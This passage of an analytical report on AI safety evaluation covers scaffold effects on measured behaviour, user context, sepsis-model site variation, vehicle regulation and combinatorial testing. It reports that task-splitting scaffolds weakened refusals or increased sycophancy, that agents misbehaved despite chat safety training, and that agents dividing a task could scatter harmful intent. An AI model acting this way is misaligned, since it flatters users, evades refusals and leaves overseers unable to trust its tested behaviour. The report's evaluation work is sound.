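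Map-reduce seems to lower scores because of the mismatch between answering an open question and then having to pick from a list. Format alone cannot explain the drop, since on BBQ and TruthfulQA the models scored higher when they answered without options, yet map-reduce lowered their scores. The extra calls do not seem to be the cause either. When three workers each saw the whole question and a fourth call combined their answers, the models got 772 of 1,100 multiple-choice responses right, the same number as with direct access.

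The test of dropped options tells us little about sycophancy, because Gringras did not repeat it for sycophancy. One clue is that Opus resisted the user's view 18.7% of the time when its sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, compared with 46.0% when they did not. This comparison is exploratory, and the questions in the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The wording inside a scaffold can matter more than its structure. Gringras ran the same chain of four calls with different instructions. With minimal instructions, accuracy on BBQ moved by less than 4 points. With instructions to check aggressively for bias, accuracy fell for every model, by amounts ranging from 2.3 points for Opus to 22.0 for Mistral, largely because the models more often answered that the question could not be settled. Instructions to check aggressively for misconceptions raised every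 model's score on TruthfulQA.

Even scaffolds with the same name can affect a model's score differently. On the same 50 questions, DeepSeek's score fell 28 points with Gringras's map-reduce scaffold but only 4 with a map-reduce scaffold built with LangChain, a popular software framework. In the LangChain version, each worker saw the original question as well as its part of it. If the bank's inventory record listed its scaffold only as "map-reduce", a tester could not tell which result applied.

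The triage assistant has no lettered options to lose, but a scaffold could split its task and separate a question about chest pain from the patient's age and medical history. A worker might then give a reasonable answer to the wrong question. Gringras's results make this plausible but don't show how often it happens.

### Why scaffold type explained only 0.5% of the variance

Gringras also found that scaffold type explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. The small figure for scaffolds comes mostly from how the calculation works, so it is weak evidence that scaffolds hardly matter.

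Each response scores 1 if safe and 0 if not. About 74% of responses were safe, so the total variance is roughly 0.74 × 0.26, or 0.19. The average safety rates in the four configurations were 75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%. The variance among these rates is about 0.0009, just under 0.5% of the total. Most of the rest comes from differences between individual questions and models. If map-reduce had lowered safety by 25 points and the other scaffolds had changed nothing, scaffold type would still have explained only 5% or 6% of the variance.

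Opposite effects also cancel out. On sycophancy, Opus lost 16.8 points and Llama gained 18.8, which average to a gain of 1 point and add almost nothing to the figure for scaffold type. The benchmarks define safety differently and vary greatly in difficulty, with direct-access scores from 34% on sycophancy to 91% on BBQ, so the choice of benchmark matters to someone comparing scores. But the hospital cannot make its assistant safer by choosing an easier benchmark, though it might by choosing a different scaffold.

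Gringras also estimated how reliable a single combined safety score would be, on a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). The estimate was 0.25, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. That interval is too wide to tell whether such a score is worthless or quite good, which is reason enough not to base a release decision on it.

On this evidence, a developer cannot assume that a behavioural score will stay the same when the scaffold changes, especially if the new scaffold removes information or adds instructions. Gringras draws a stronger conclusion, that developers need to test each specific configuration. But many of the measured changes were small, so some configurations can probably share a test, though choosing which ones is a separate problem.

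Gringras's study has other limitations. It measured bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals, but did not test whether scaffolds change a model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks. The ReAct agent had no access to the web or to outside software. Gringras built the test system mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, but the map-reduce effect is still a loss of 5.6 points when Opus's results are excluded.

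### The same answer can be safe for one person and unsafe for another

The context, C, can matter even when nothing else changes. In *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered everyday questions about health and money. OpenAI's o3 model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without knowing who had asked and once with a profile of the user. People with professional experience in health care or finance wrote the profiles, which described users of low to high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable user might have a chronic illness, heavy debts and nobody to turn to.

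The answers scored about 5 ("safe") without a user profile but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users, although the model's weights, its configuration and the wording of the answers were identical.

Real users often reveal something about themselves, so Kempermann and colleagues also added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question. For highly vulnerable users, the scores rose to almost 4 but remained about a point lower than when the judge had no profile. The scores did not differ significantly between the facts professionals considered most relevant and the facts users said they would be most likely to mention, and the two lists were nearly the same.

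Nobody checked the judge's ratings against those of human experts. A judge that has just read a list of someone's problems might mark down almost any advice, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. Still, a test that ignores the user seems unlikely to show whether advice is safe for a particular patient. The same applies to where a model is used, since medical software that works well at one hospital can do worse at another.

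Information about the user can also change what the model does. Gringras cites IatroBench, a benchmark on which all five models it could test gave patients less information about a clinical case than they gave physicians. If the developer's testers pose as doctors, their results may not apply to an assistant for patients.

Memory has a related effect. According to *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026), harmless long-term memories about a user can make a model more inclined to see a harmful request as legitimate, which substantially weakened safety across the models studied. Some of the conversation histories were synthetic, and the agents had no tools beyond memory. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) tests agents that do have tools. It varies one fact an agent might hold in memory, a disclosure about the user's mental health, and measures how often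 the agent completes or refuses harmful tasks. The triage assistant keeps nothing between patients, so a memory effect could not build up there. One could build up in the agent used inside the developer, which keeps shared notes for weeks, and a test that starts with empty memory would miss that effect.

*PSG-Agent* (2025) proposes safeguards that take account of the user's profession, health and tolerance for risk, because the same action can be harmless for one person and unsafe for another. Such safeguards need information about the user that the hospital may have but the developer usually doesn't.

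### Limits on ability carry over better than good behaviour

The main argument for judging models is that if a well-tested model can't do a dangerous task, no deployment of it can either. The argument works when the tested configuration includes the deployed one. For example, testers may give an agent a terminal, a web browser and expert prompts, while the triage assistant can only look up patient records.

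Write A(M, S) for the best that model M can do on a dangerous task with configuration S. If a stronger configuration S* offers everything that S does and more, then

A(M, S) ≤ A(M, S*)

If elicitation is thorough, a limit on what the model can do with S* therefore also applies to every configuration S* includes, even untested ones.

There is no similar ordering for good behaviour. Map-reduce made Opus more sycophantic and Llama less so, which means no single scaffold is the worst case for every model. Removing part of a configuration can also make behaviour worse. If the hospital deleted an instruction to ask for missing details, its assistant would be simpler and probably less safe. One good result shows how the model behaves in one configuration. To say much about the others, a developer would need many such results or a convincing account of why the model behaves well.

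The same applies to safeguards that depend on the model's behaviour, such as refusals. Besides Llama's lapse under map-reduce, Gringras cites MacDiarmid and colleagues, who found that safety training with chat-like prompts did not prevent misaligned behaviour when the model worked as an agent. A developer that tested this model only in chat would have seen good results and wrongly concluded that it was aligned as an agent too.

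None of these studies directly compares how well limits on ability and good behaviour carry over, so the asymmetry is supported more by logic than by measurement. Gringras provides one relevant result from a control test in which the six models answered 500 factual questions about AI. No scaffold significantly lowered their scores, but Opus scored 49.2% with direct access and 60.0% under map-reduce. If these had been questions about pathogens, a test with direct access alone would have underestimated what Opus knew.

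A limit on a model's ability also rules out only the harms that require that ability. The hospital's worst everyday risk is that the assistant misjudges chest pain. This would be a failure of ability, so proving that the model is too weak to design a pathogen does not reduce that risk.

### Where a limit on ability stops holding

New tools can invalidate the limit because the tested configuration no longer includes everything in the deployed one. A model that could not design a dangerous DNA sequence with a terminal and a browser might manage it with specialist biology software, because it would only need to operate the program. That software might not have existed when the model was tested. A developer can at least record which tools its testers used, so that no one applies the result to a deployment with a tool outside the list. Vishwarupe and colleagues similarly recommend that every report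 of an alignment claim state which combinations of M, S and C its evidence covers.

Fine-tuning changes M itself. Training on past triage cases is unlikely to teach a model to make weapons, but training on detailed laboratory protocols might teach it skills that the original lacked. If testers fine-tune the model as part of elicitation, the limit also applies to versions trained with similar data and effort, but not to a version trained by a customer with better data. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, so a version with no new abilities may still comply with harmful requests that the original refused.

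Several agents can succeed where one usually fails. If a single attempt at a cyberattack works 1% of the time and attempts are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 agents succeeds. Real attempts by copies of one model would often fail for the same reason, which lowers this chance, but agents that share what they learn could raise it. The attacker must also be able to tell which attempt worked, which is easier when breaking into a computer than when designing a pathogen.

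Agents can also divide a task so that none of them sees all of it. Gringras predicts that scaffolds that break up a task will scatter harmful intent, so that each worker receives a request that looks innocent. Gringras did not test this on dangerous tasks, although Llama's weaker refusals under map-reduce are consistent with the prediction. A developer that wants its limit to cover groups of agents would have to test groups, and allow them at least as many attempts and as much communication as a customer could arrange.

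## What hospitals and vehicle fleets show about testing at one site

The experiments with scaffolds and prompts mostly used benchmark questions, so they cannot show how much one product's performance varies in ordinary use. Hospitals provide better evidence, because hundreds of them have used the same commercial model to predict sepsis and researchers have measured its accuracy at many sites. Makers of automated vehicles have a similar problem when they take one driving system to a new city, and regulators have recently written international rules to address it.

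### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Each hospital picks a threshold, and staff get an alert when a patient's score reaches it.

The usual measure of accuracy for such a model is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from studies at three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

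In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on the records of 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63 (Healthcare IT News: *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). At an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

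It also produced many false alarms. According to a summary by NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases and sent alerts for 18% of patients. That is roughly 6,900 hospitalisations, of which about 840 involved sepsis. Staff who responded to every alert would have examined about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The Michigan team used clinical criteria from US health agencies. The model also had a problem with its inputs, which included antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises after the order can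 look accurate without giving the doctor any new information.

Michigan was not an exception. The meta-analysis combined three studies, one of them covering nine hospitals, totaling 922,754 patients or hospital stays. It found an average AUROC of 0.65, below Epic's entire range. It also attributed 99.7% of the variation between results to real differences rather than chance. With so much data, even small differences would push that percentage close to 100, so the spread of results is more informative. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the AUROC in outside validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

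### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and each hospital can fine-tune it on its own past patients' records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) measured the new version in live use at four US health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. To compare the sites fairly, the study found the score cutoff at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

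| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of hospital | One academic centre | One academic centre | Six academic and community hospitals | One safety-net hospital |
| Patient encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
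| Median warning time | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis rate after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version did better than the original at all four sites, where the original's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But performance still differed between sites after local fine-tuning. Because every site had fine-tuned the model, the study can't show how much the fine-tuning helped.

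Epic's tests of the new version, again at three sites, gave AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.86. Wong and colleagues call their results at four other sites consistent with those figures, and on average they are. But Epic's range, though honestly reported, predicted the results at the individual sites poorly. Only Oregon's fell inside it, while Michigan's was just below and the other two were well above.

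The alert threshold varied even more than the accuracy. Michigan's threshold for catching 60% of its cases was 14, so at Emory's threshold of 37 it would have caught fewer, and probably far fewer. If Emory had copied Michigan's threshold, it would have caught more cases but given staff too many alerts.

### Why the same model performs differently

Patient mix probably explains much of the variation. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at recognising sepsis that begins before a patient reaches hospital than sepsis that develops during a long and complicated stay. At Emory, 71.5% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 38.9% at Michigan. The two academic centres also had sicker patients, longer stays and more sepsis, so four sites are too few to show how much each factor contributed.

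The rate of sepsis affects alerts even when the model is equally accurate. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than in Oregon. The share of alerts that are correct is

correct share = (sensitivity × rate) / (sensitivity × rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − rate))

Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without sepsis that it does not flag. At MetroHealth, the model's sensitivity was 0.60 and its specificity was 0.96. Because the sepsis rate there was 1.8%, only about a fifth of the alerts were correct. If the rate had been 6.4%, as in Oregon, about half would have been correct.

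How quickly a hospital runs blood counts also affects how many sepsis cases the system catches, because the model can't make reliable predictions in a patient's first hour without one. The study followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases, so the threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases caught only about 42% of all cases there, compared with about 54% at Emory. Faster blood counts could therefore improve detection more than a better model would.

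Local ordering habits affect the measured sepsis rate. The researchers counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if staff had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. If one hospital orders these more readily than another, it will record more sepsis among identical patients. An alert can also prompt a doctor to place the orders that later make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues could not rule this out, but they found that sepsis rates at the four sites had not changed after the new model was introduced, which is some reassurance.

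How staff respond is the least well understood cause. A hospital would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis in the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make them more accurate. Nurses who receive so many false alarms may start ignoring them, in which case the hospital would get little benefit from an accurate model. The study did not measure whether the model saved lives.

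Most of these causes belong to C, the context, in the formula B = f(M, S, C). The sepsis model produces only a number from a fixed set of inputs, yet its performance still depended heavily on the hospital where it was used. The triage assistant reads free text and writes advice, so its performance can vary between hospitals in more ways.

### How many medical AI devices had tests at several sites

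*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reviewed the public documents for 691 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by the end of 2023. The documents gave the locations of test sites for only 127 devices (18.4%). These devices had a median of four test sites, and at least three-quarters had two or more. The documents therefore confirm testing at two or more sites for at least about 95 devices, or 14% of the total.

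The true share could be much higher, since a company may test at several hospitals without publishing where. But a hospital considering one of the other devices can't tell from these documents whether anyone has tested it on patients like its own. Almost half of the devices had no published details of any study.

The FDA's clearance process may contribute to this. Of the 691 devices, 668 used a route called 510(k). *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* explains that a company using this route shows that its device is equivalent to an existing one. The company can therefore rely partly on evidence about an older product, much as an AI developer might argue that a new model is similar enough to the last one to be covered by the same assessment.

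A newer review, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, covers devices cleared or approved by December 2025. It looked for trials and evidence of clinical benefit rather than counting sites. The number of devices had almost doubled since the earlier review, but only three had been tested on patient outcomes, and evidence that the devices help patients remained very rare.

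Better counts of test sites may become easy to produce. In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, researchers had a language model extract the number of test sites from FDA summaries, and it agreed with human readers for 82% of 130 devices. AI developers could make similar counts possible for their own products by publishing a list of tested configurations in a standard format.

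### Operational design domains

An automated vehicle's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which its maker intends the system to drive. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of draft United Nations rules, lists what the manufacturer must describe:

- geographic limits
- road types, road conditions and speed limits
- weather and lighting
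- other road users and traffic.

Suppose a robotaxi company has a good record in a dry city with wide streets and wants to expand to a city with snow, trams and narrow lanes. The software is the same, but the company has not shown that it works in most of the new conditions. The second city's officials can learn little about how the cars handle snow from the first city's crash record, however long that record is.

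Permission also stops at legal borders, even when driving conditions are similar. In the United States, rules differ from state to state, and a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026 would replace them with a clearer federal framework. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, manufacturers feared that countries would block vehicles developed for other markets. Governments can solve this legal problem by agreeing to accept each other's approvals, but such an agreement provides no evidence about how a vehicle drives in snow.

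### The UN regulation on automated driving

The new UN rules require a vehicle to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Sidley notes that the draft turns this standard into general requirements, such as not causing collisions, but sets no numerical limits. To deal with varied conditions, regulators rely on three kinds of evidence instead of a single test that every vehicle must pass.

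First, the manufacturer must run a *safety management system*, the procedures and responsibilities by which a company finds and controls hazards. This system must be audited and must cover the full life cycle of the driving system (UN News, 2026). The auditors examine the company as well as the vehicle.

The manufacturer must also write a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk within its design domain. The evidence comes from simulations, test tracks and real roads. Because simulations can be inaccurate, authorities assess whether they are credible and can ask for demonstrations or more tests.

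After launch, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles in service, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use what it learns to update its list of hazards. Vehicles must record the data that investigators need.

These parts compensate for each other's weaknesses. A safety case written before launch may miss a hazard, such as an unusual tram crossing, that reports from the road can reveal. Those reports help only if someone acts on them, so the audit checks whether the company has the people and procedures to do so. A company with excellent procedures can still build a bad product, so regulators need the safety case too. However, "unreasonable risk" has no numerical threshold, so two regulators could disagree about the same safety case.

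Governments voted for the rules in June 2026 under two separate treaties. Under one of them, a 1958 agreement, countries accept each other's approvals, so a vehicle approved in one can be sold in another without further checks. The version of the rules under that agreement, Regulation No. 185, was still a draft according to a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). It counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months, and it would enter into force on the day of adoption, in late January 2027 at the earliest.

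The United States, China and Canada voted for the same rules under a 1998 agreement, which does not require countries to accept each other's approvals. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, explains in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that each country must start its own process for bringing the rules into national law. The law firm Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not do so. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and is accepting comments until July 2027.

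There is no record yet of how well this approach works, and regulators are still fixing problems in it. Working papers from autumn 2026, collected by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, raise two problems that AI developers would recognise. The UK found requirements in the text that had no matching assessment method. Japan asked how to regulate systems in which one AI model does the whole driving task, because investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure or find its cause.

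### How far the comparison with AI models goes

Sepsis models and driving systems each do one task. Hospitals can check a sepsis model's predictions against what happened to patients, although Epic and the Michigan researchers disagreed even about what counted as sepsis. For driving systems, crashes are fairly easy to count, and near misses give some warning before a crash. A general-purpose model does many tasks, so nobody can draw up one list of outcomes that would show whether it works.

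Many of the model's deployments are for a specific job, though. The hospital uses the triage assistant to judge how urgent cases are, and can later find out which patients needed urgent care. The comparison therefore works much better for a deployment like this one than for the underlying model. It is weak for the agent used inside the developer, because researchers there give it loosely worded goals.

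Local validation transfers well to the triage assistant. The hospital could run it on real cases for several weeks without showing its advice to the nurses, then compare the advice with how sick each patient turned out to be. It could use the results to set how cautious the assistant should be, just as each hospital needs to set its own threshold for sepsis alerts. It would have to repeat the test after major changes, and occasionally even without them, because patients and staff habits shift over time.

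The main obstacle is cost. An editorial published with the 2021 study argued that health systems must support data scientists who can evaluate such models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. A large hospital may be able to support them, but a small clinic or a shop with a chatbot can't. Most small deployments will have to rely on tests of similar deployments.

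Local validation also can't show that the assistant would refuse to help with a biological weapon. Someone who wants dangerous help can try one deployment after another until a filter fails, whereas patients with sepsis don't seek out the hospital where the model works worst. Average accuracy over many hospitals is useful for judging a triage model, and a bad result at one hospital harms mainly that hospital's patients. But a single weak deployment, such as a feedback platform with its filters off, can undo the protection against misuse that all the others provide.

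In-service reporting has a similar limit. Car makers can learn from minor crashes and near misses because these are common and most do little damage. An AI developer can count blocked requests and other warning signs, but nobody knows how well these predict a catastrophe that has never happened. So for the most severe harms, a developer needs convincing evidence of safety before it deploys the model.

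Design domains apply only partly to AI models. Once a developer has recorded which tools and permissions its tests covered, software could enforce those limits. Limits on what the model is used for are harder to enforce. A car can compare its position with a map and pull over if it has left its permitted area, but it may be hard to detect when a nurse starts asking the triage assistant about drug doses, because both uses consist of typed medical questions.

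The strongest candidate for borrowing is the practice of approving the organisation as well as the product. No regulator could inspect thousands of configurations one by one, but an auditor could check whether the developer learns about new configurations, tests the risky ones and acts on the results. At Anthropic, for instance, an auditor could have asked how the company would notice if traffic were bypassing its filters. Hospitals would also need some scrutiny, because they control many of the factors that made the sepsis model's performance vary.

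Audits of organisations also appeal to companies that update their products often. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed regulating AI in vehicles through company processes, partly so that regulators would not have to re-approve every model update. The FDA takes a narrower approach to medical devices, approving a plan for certain changes in advance. The Dutch approach relies more on the audit, so its safety depends on how well auditors can spot companies that follow their procedures only on paper.

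Even vehicle regulators have not worked out how to divide approval between a supplier and the company that builds the final product, and AI models are usually supplied this way. A UK paper collected by GlobalAutoRegs considers approving the driving system separately from the car, which would avoid repeated assessments when several car makers use the same system. But the paper warns that some requirements are hard to split, that companies may withhold information from each other, and that legal responsibility could be unclear. A hospital faces the same problems, with more companies involved, when it buys its assistant from a software vendor that gets the model through a cloud platform.

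## Choosing which configurations to test, and how many tests are enough

Most small deployments have to rely on tests of similar ones, so the developer has to decide which deployments are alike, test some of each kind, and work out how much can be concluded from a clean result. In its scaling policy, Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together, "with appropriate justification for any such groupings". Anthropic does not define appropriate justification there, and the clause covers only groups of models, although configurations need grouping even more.

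A workable procedure has four steps:

1. List the settings that could change the risk in question.
2. Group the configurations that should behave alike with respect to that risk.
3. Test the most dangerous configuration that someone could plausibly set up.
4. Sample the remaining groups, with more tests for those that carry heavy traffic or could do severe harm.

### Listing settings and forming groups

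The fields of the inventory record are a good starting list, but different fields matter for different risks. Tools, fine-tuning and filters can all affect whether someone gets help with a biological weapon, while the wording of a hospital's triage protocol probably makes little difference. That wording matters a great deal when the risk is misjudging a patient's chest pain, and the biological filter then hardly matters. A developer therefore needs to group configurations separately for each risk.

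Software testers have long used groups of this kind, which they call *equivalence classes*. When an input has too many possible values to test them all, they divide the values into classes and test one or two from each. This assumes that if the software handles one value in a class correctly, it will handle the others correctly too. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) state this assumption in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* and think it is often reasonable if the tester has chosen the classes well.

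Language model configurations are harder to group well than inputs such as temperature readings, because system prompts have no natural dividing lines like the freezing point. Groups that suit one model may also not suit another, since Gringras found that models reacted differently to the same scaffold. A developer should therefore treat its groups as guesses to check, and it is safer to start with too many than too few. If a change from the default settings requires a deployment to have its own inventory record, the deployment should also go in a separate group until there is evidence that the change is harmless.

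### Three ways to choose

Testing only the worst case works well for dangerous abilities but less well for behaviour, where no single configuration is the worst for every model. Testers can also look for the worst case in the wrong place. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that searching for prompts that make a model misbehave can turn up failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss real ones if the search explores the wrong kinds of attack.

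Alternatively, the developer could draw a representative sample of requests from actual traffic. Of the three strategies, only this one shows how often the model fails in ordinary use. But it covers small deployments poorly. If triage assistants produced 0.01% of all requests, a random sample of 3,000 would contain 0.3 of their requests on average, so most samples would contain none. The developer can fix this by setting a minimum number of tests for every group whose failures could be severe, then weighting each group's results by its share of traffic when calculating the overall failure rate. Even then, the sample leaves out configurations that nobody uses yet.

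The remaining strategy is to cover every pair of settings, regardless of how common or dangerous each pair is. This can uncover an unexpected clash, such as a memory feature that works badly with one scaffold, but it does not produce a failure rate.

The strategies support different claims, so a developer needs all three. A worst-case test can support the claim that no customer can get weapons help from the model, but a developer needs a representative sample to support the claim that the triage assistant rarely makes mistakes.

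### Covering every pair with 16 configurations

Imagine that five settings matter and each has four options. That makes 4⁵, or 1,024, configurations. An *orthogonal array* is a list of combinations in which every pair of options appears equally often. Lin and Stufken (2025), in *Orthogonal Arrays*, show how to build one for this case with just 16 rows. Applied to invented settings, it looks like this:

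| Test | Tool | Scaffold | Human approval | Memory | Filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records | Simple loop | Every action | None | Standard |
| 2 | Records | Critic | Finished work | Long-term | Reduced |
| 3 | Records | Map-reduce | None | Shared | Off |
| 4 | Records | Agent team | Risky actions | One session | Extra |
| 5 | Browser | Simple loop | None | One session | Reduced |
| 6 | Browser | Critic | Risky actions | Shared | Standard |
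| 7 | Browser | Map-reduce | Every action | Long-term | Extra |
| 8 | Browser | Agent team | Finished work | None | Off |
| 9 | Email | Simple loop | Risky actions | Long-term | Off |
| 10 | Email | Critic | None | None | Extra |
| 11 | Email | Map-reduce | Finished work | One session | Standard |
| 12 | Email | Agent team | Every action | Shared | Reduced |
| 13 | Terminal | Simple loop | Finished work | Shared | Extra |
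| 14 | Terminal | Critic | Every action | One session | Off |
| 15 | Terminal | Map-reduce | Risky actions | None | Reduced |
| 16 | Terminal | Agent team | None | Long-term | Standard |

For any two columns, each combination of options appears in exactly one row. The five settings form 10 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of options, for a total of 160. Each row covers 10 of these, so 16 rows cover all 160 without repeating any.

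As Lin and Stufken explain, if only two settings affect the result, an array like this shows their full effect, whichever two they are. If more than two matter, the results become ambiguous. In this array, the tool and scaffold together determine the other three settings, so if the four tests with filters off go badly, the cause could be the missing filters or particular pairings of tool and scaffold. To find out which, the developer would need further tests that change one setting at a time.

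Some options also cannot occur together in practice. Testers can then use a *covering array*, in which every pair of options that can occur together appears at least once, but not necessarily equally often.

### Why pairs may not be enough

None of the 16 tests combines a terminal, no human approval and no filters. Test 16 has a terminal and no approval, but the standard filters are on. In test 14 the filters are off, but a person approves every action. Test 3 has neither approval nor filters, but the model can reach only records. If the model did serious damage only when all three conditions held, it would pass every test, although 16 of the 1,024 configurations would be dangerous. The array covers only a quarter of all possible combinations of three options.

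Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compared failure reports from several kinds of ordinary software and counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each failure. Testing all pairs of conditions would have revealed 97% of the faults in 109 recalled medical devices, and the most complex fault needed four conditions. One or two conditions were enough to trigger just over 70% of failures in early versions of a web browser and a web server, but a few failures seemed to need as many as six. In software that planned the actions of a NASA spacecraft, testing pairs found more than 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of others.

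Testing pairs still finds more defects than relying on testers' intuition. Across ten projects, Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) found that it revealed 2.4 times as many per hour as tests chosen by hand, and 13% more in total.

For stronger assurance, NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering all combinations of four to six settings, though this does not guarantee finding every defect. In the invented example, covering every combination of three settings takes 64 configurations, and covering every combination of four takes 256. The savings grow with the number of settings. A system with 20 inputs and 10 options for each input has 10²⁰ configurations. Kuhn and colleagues cite a tool that covers all pairs of input values for such a system in 180 tests, and they estimate that about 20,000 tests would cover every combination of four.

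These findings may be too optimistic for language models. A conventional program usually fails whenever the triggering conditions hold, but a model may fail once in a thousand attempts with the same settings, so the developer has to run each row of the array many times. Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events. An agent's failure may depend on what happened over its last twenty steps, which no list of starting settings captures.

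A developer that already has a large set of tests does not need to start again. NIST researchers have developed ways to measure which combinations an existing set covers. Applying them to the inventory could show that nobody has tested a terminal with the filters off.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the developer runs 3,000 tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

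(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%

The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. At 10 million requests a day, that still allows about 10,000 failures a day. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the developer would need about 30 million tests without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real requests and that the grader detects every failure. If it misses half, the bound doubles to 0.2%.

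### Why 3,000 tests can be worth only 97

Tests are rarely independent. If the 3,000 tests come from 10 configurations with 300 tests each, results from the same configuration will tend to agree, because they share a system prompt, tools and filters. Statisticians measure this agreement with the *intraclass correlation*, ρ. It is 0 if the configuration makes no difference and 1 if all tests of a configuration give the same result. With n tests in total and m in each configuration, the number of independent tests that would be equally informative is about

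n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.1, this is 3,000 / 30.9, or about 97. The upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 3%, which would allow about 300,000 failures a day.

The table shows this limit for two ways of dividing 3,000 clean tests:

| Assumed correlation | 10 configurations, 300 tests each | 300 configurations, 10 tests each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
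| 0.01 | 0.40% | 0.11% |
| 0.1 | 3.0% | 0.19% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 0.55% |
| 1 | 26% | 1.0% |

The 26% figure is the easiest to check. If each configuration either always fails or never does, ten configurations with no failures count as ten observations. Even if 26% of all configurations always failed, there would be a 5% chance of picking ten that never do.

Spreading the tests over more configurations lowers the limit a great deal. At a correlation of 0.1, it is 16 times lower with 300 configurations than with 10. But setting up a new configuration takes much more work than running another prompt, especially if it needs a copy of a customer's tools.

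If every test passes, all configurations look the same and the data cannot show whether failures would cluster, so the developer has to assume a value for the correlation. It can get a plausible value by measuring how strongly a milder, more common failure clusters, such as refusing harmless requests. Severe failures may cluster more strongly, so the developer should choose a higher value and publish the limit for several values.

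These limits apply to a whole group only if the developer picked configurations from it at random. Neither the 16 rows of the orthogonal array nor a hand-picked worst case is a random sample, so finding no failures in them is weak evidence about the failure rate in ordinary use.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, developed a way to learn more from tests that the model passes. They estimate the probability that a given query produces a bad answer, which they call its *elicitation probability*, whereas an ordinary test records only whether one answer was bad. They estimate it by repeating the query many times or by using the probabilities the model assigns to particular words. A query that fails to get instructions for making chlorine gas ten times in a row might still succeed once in a thousand attempts.

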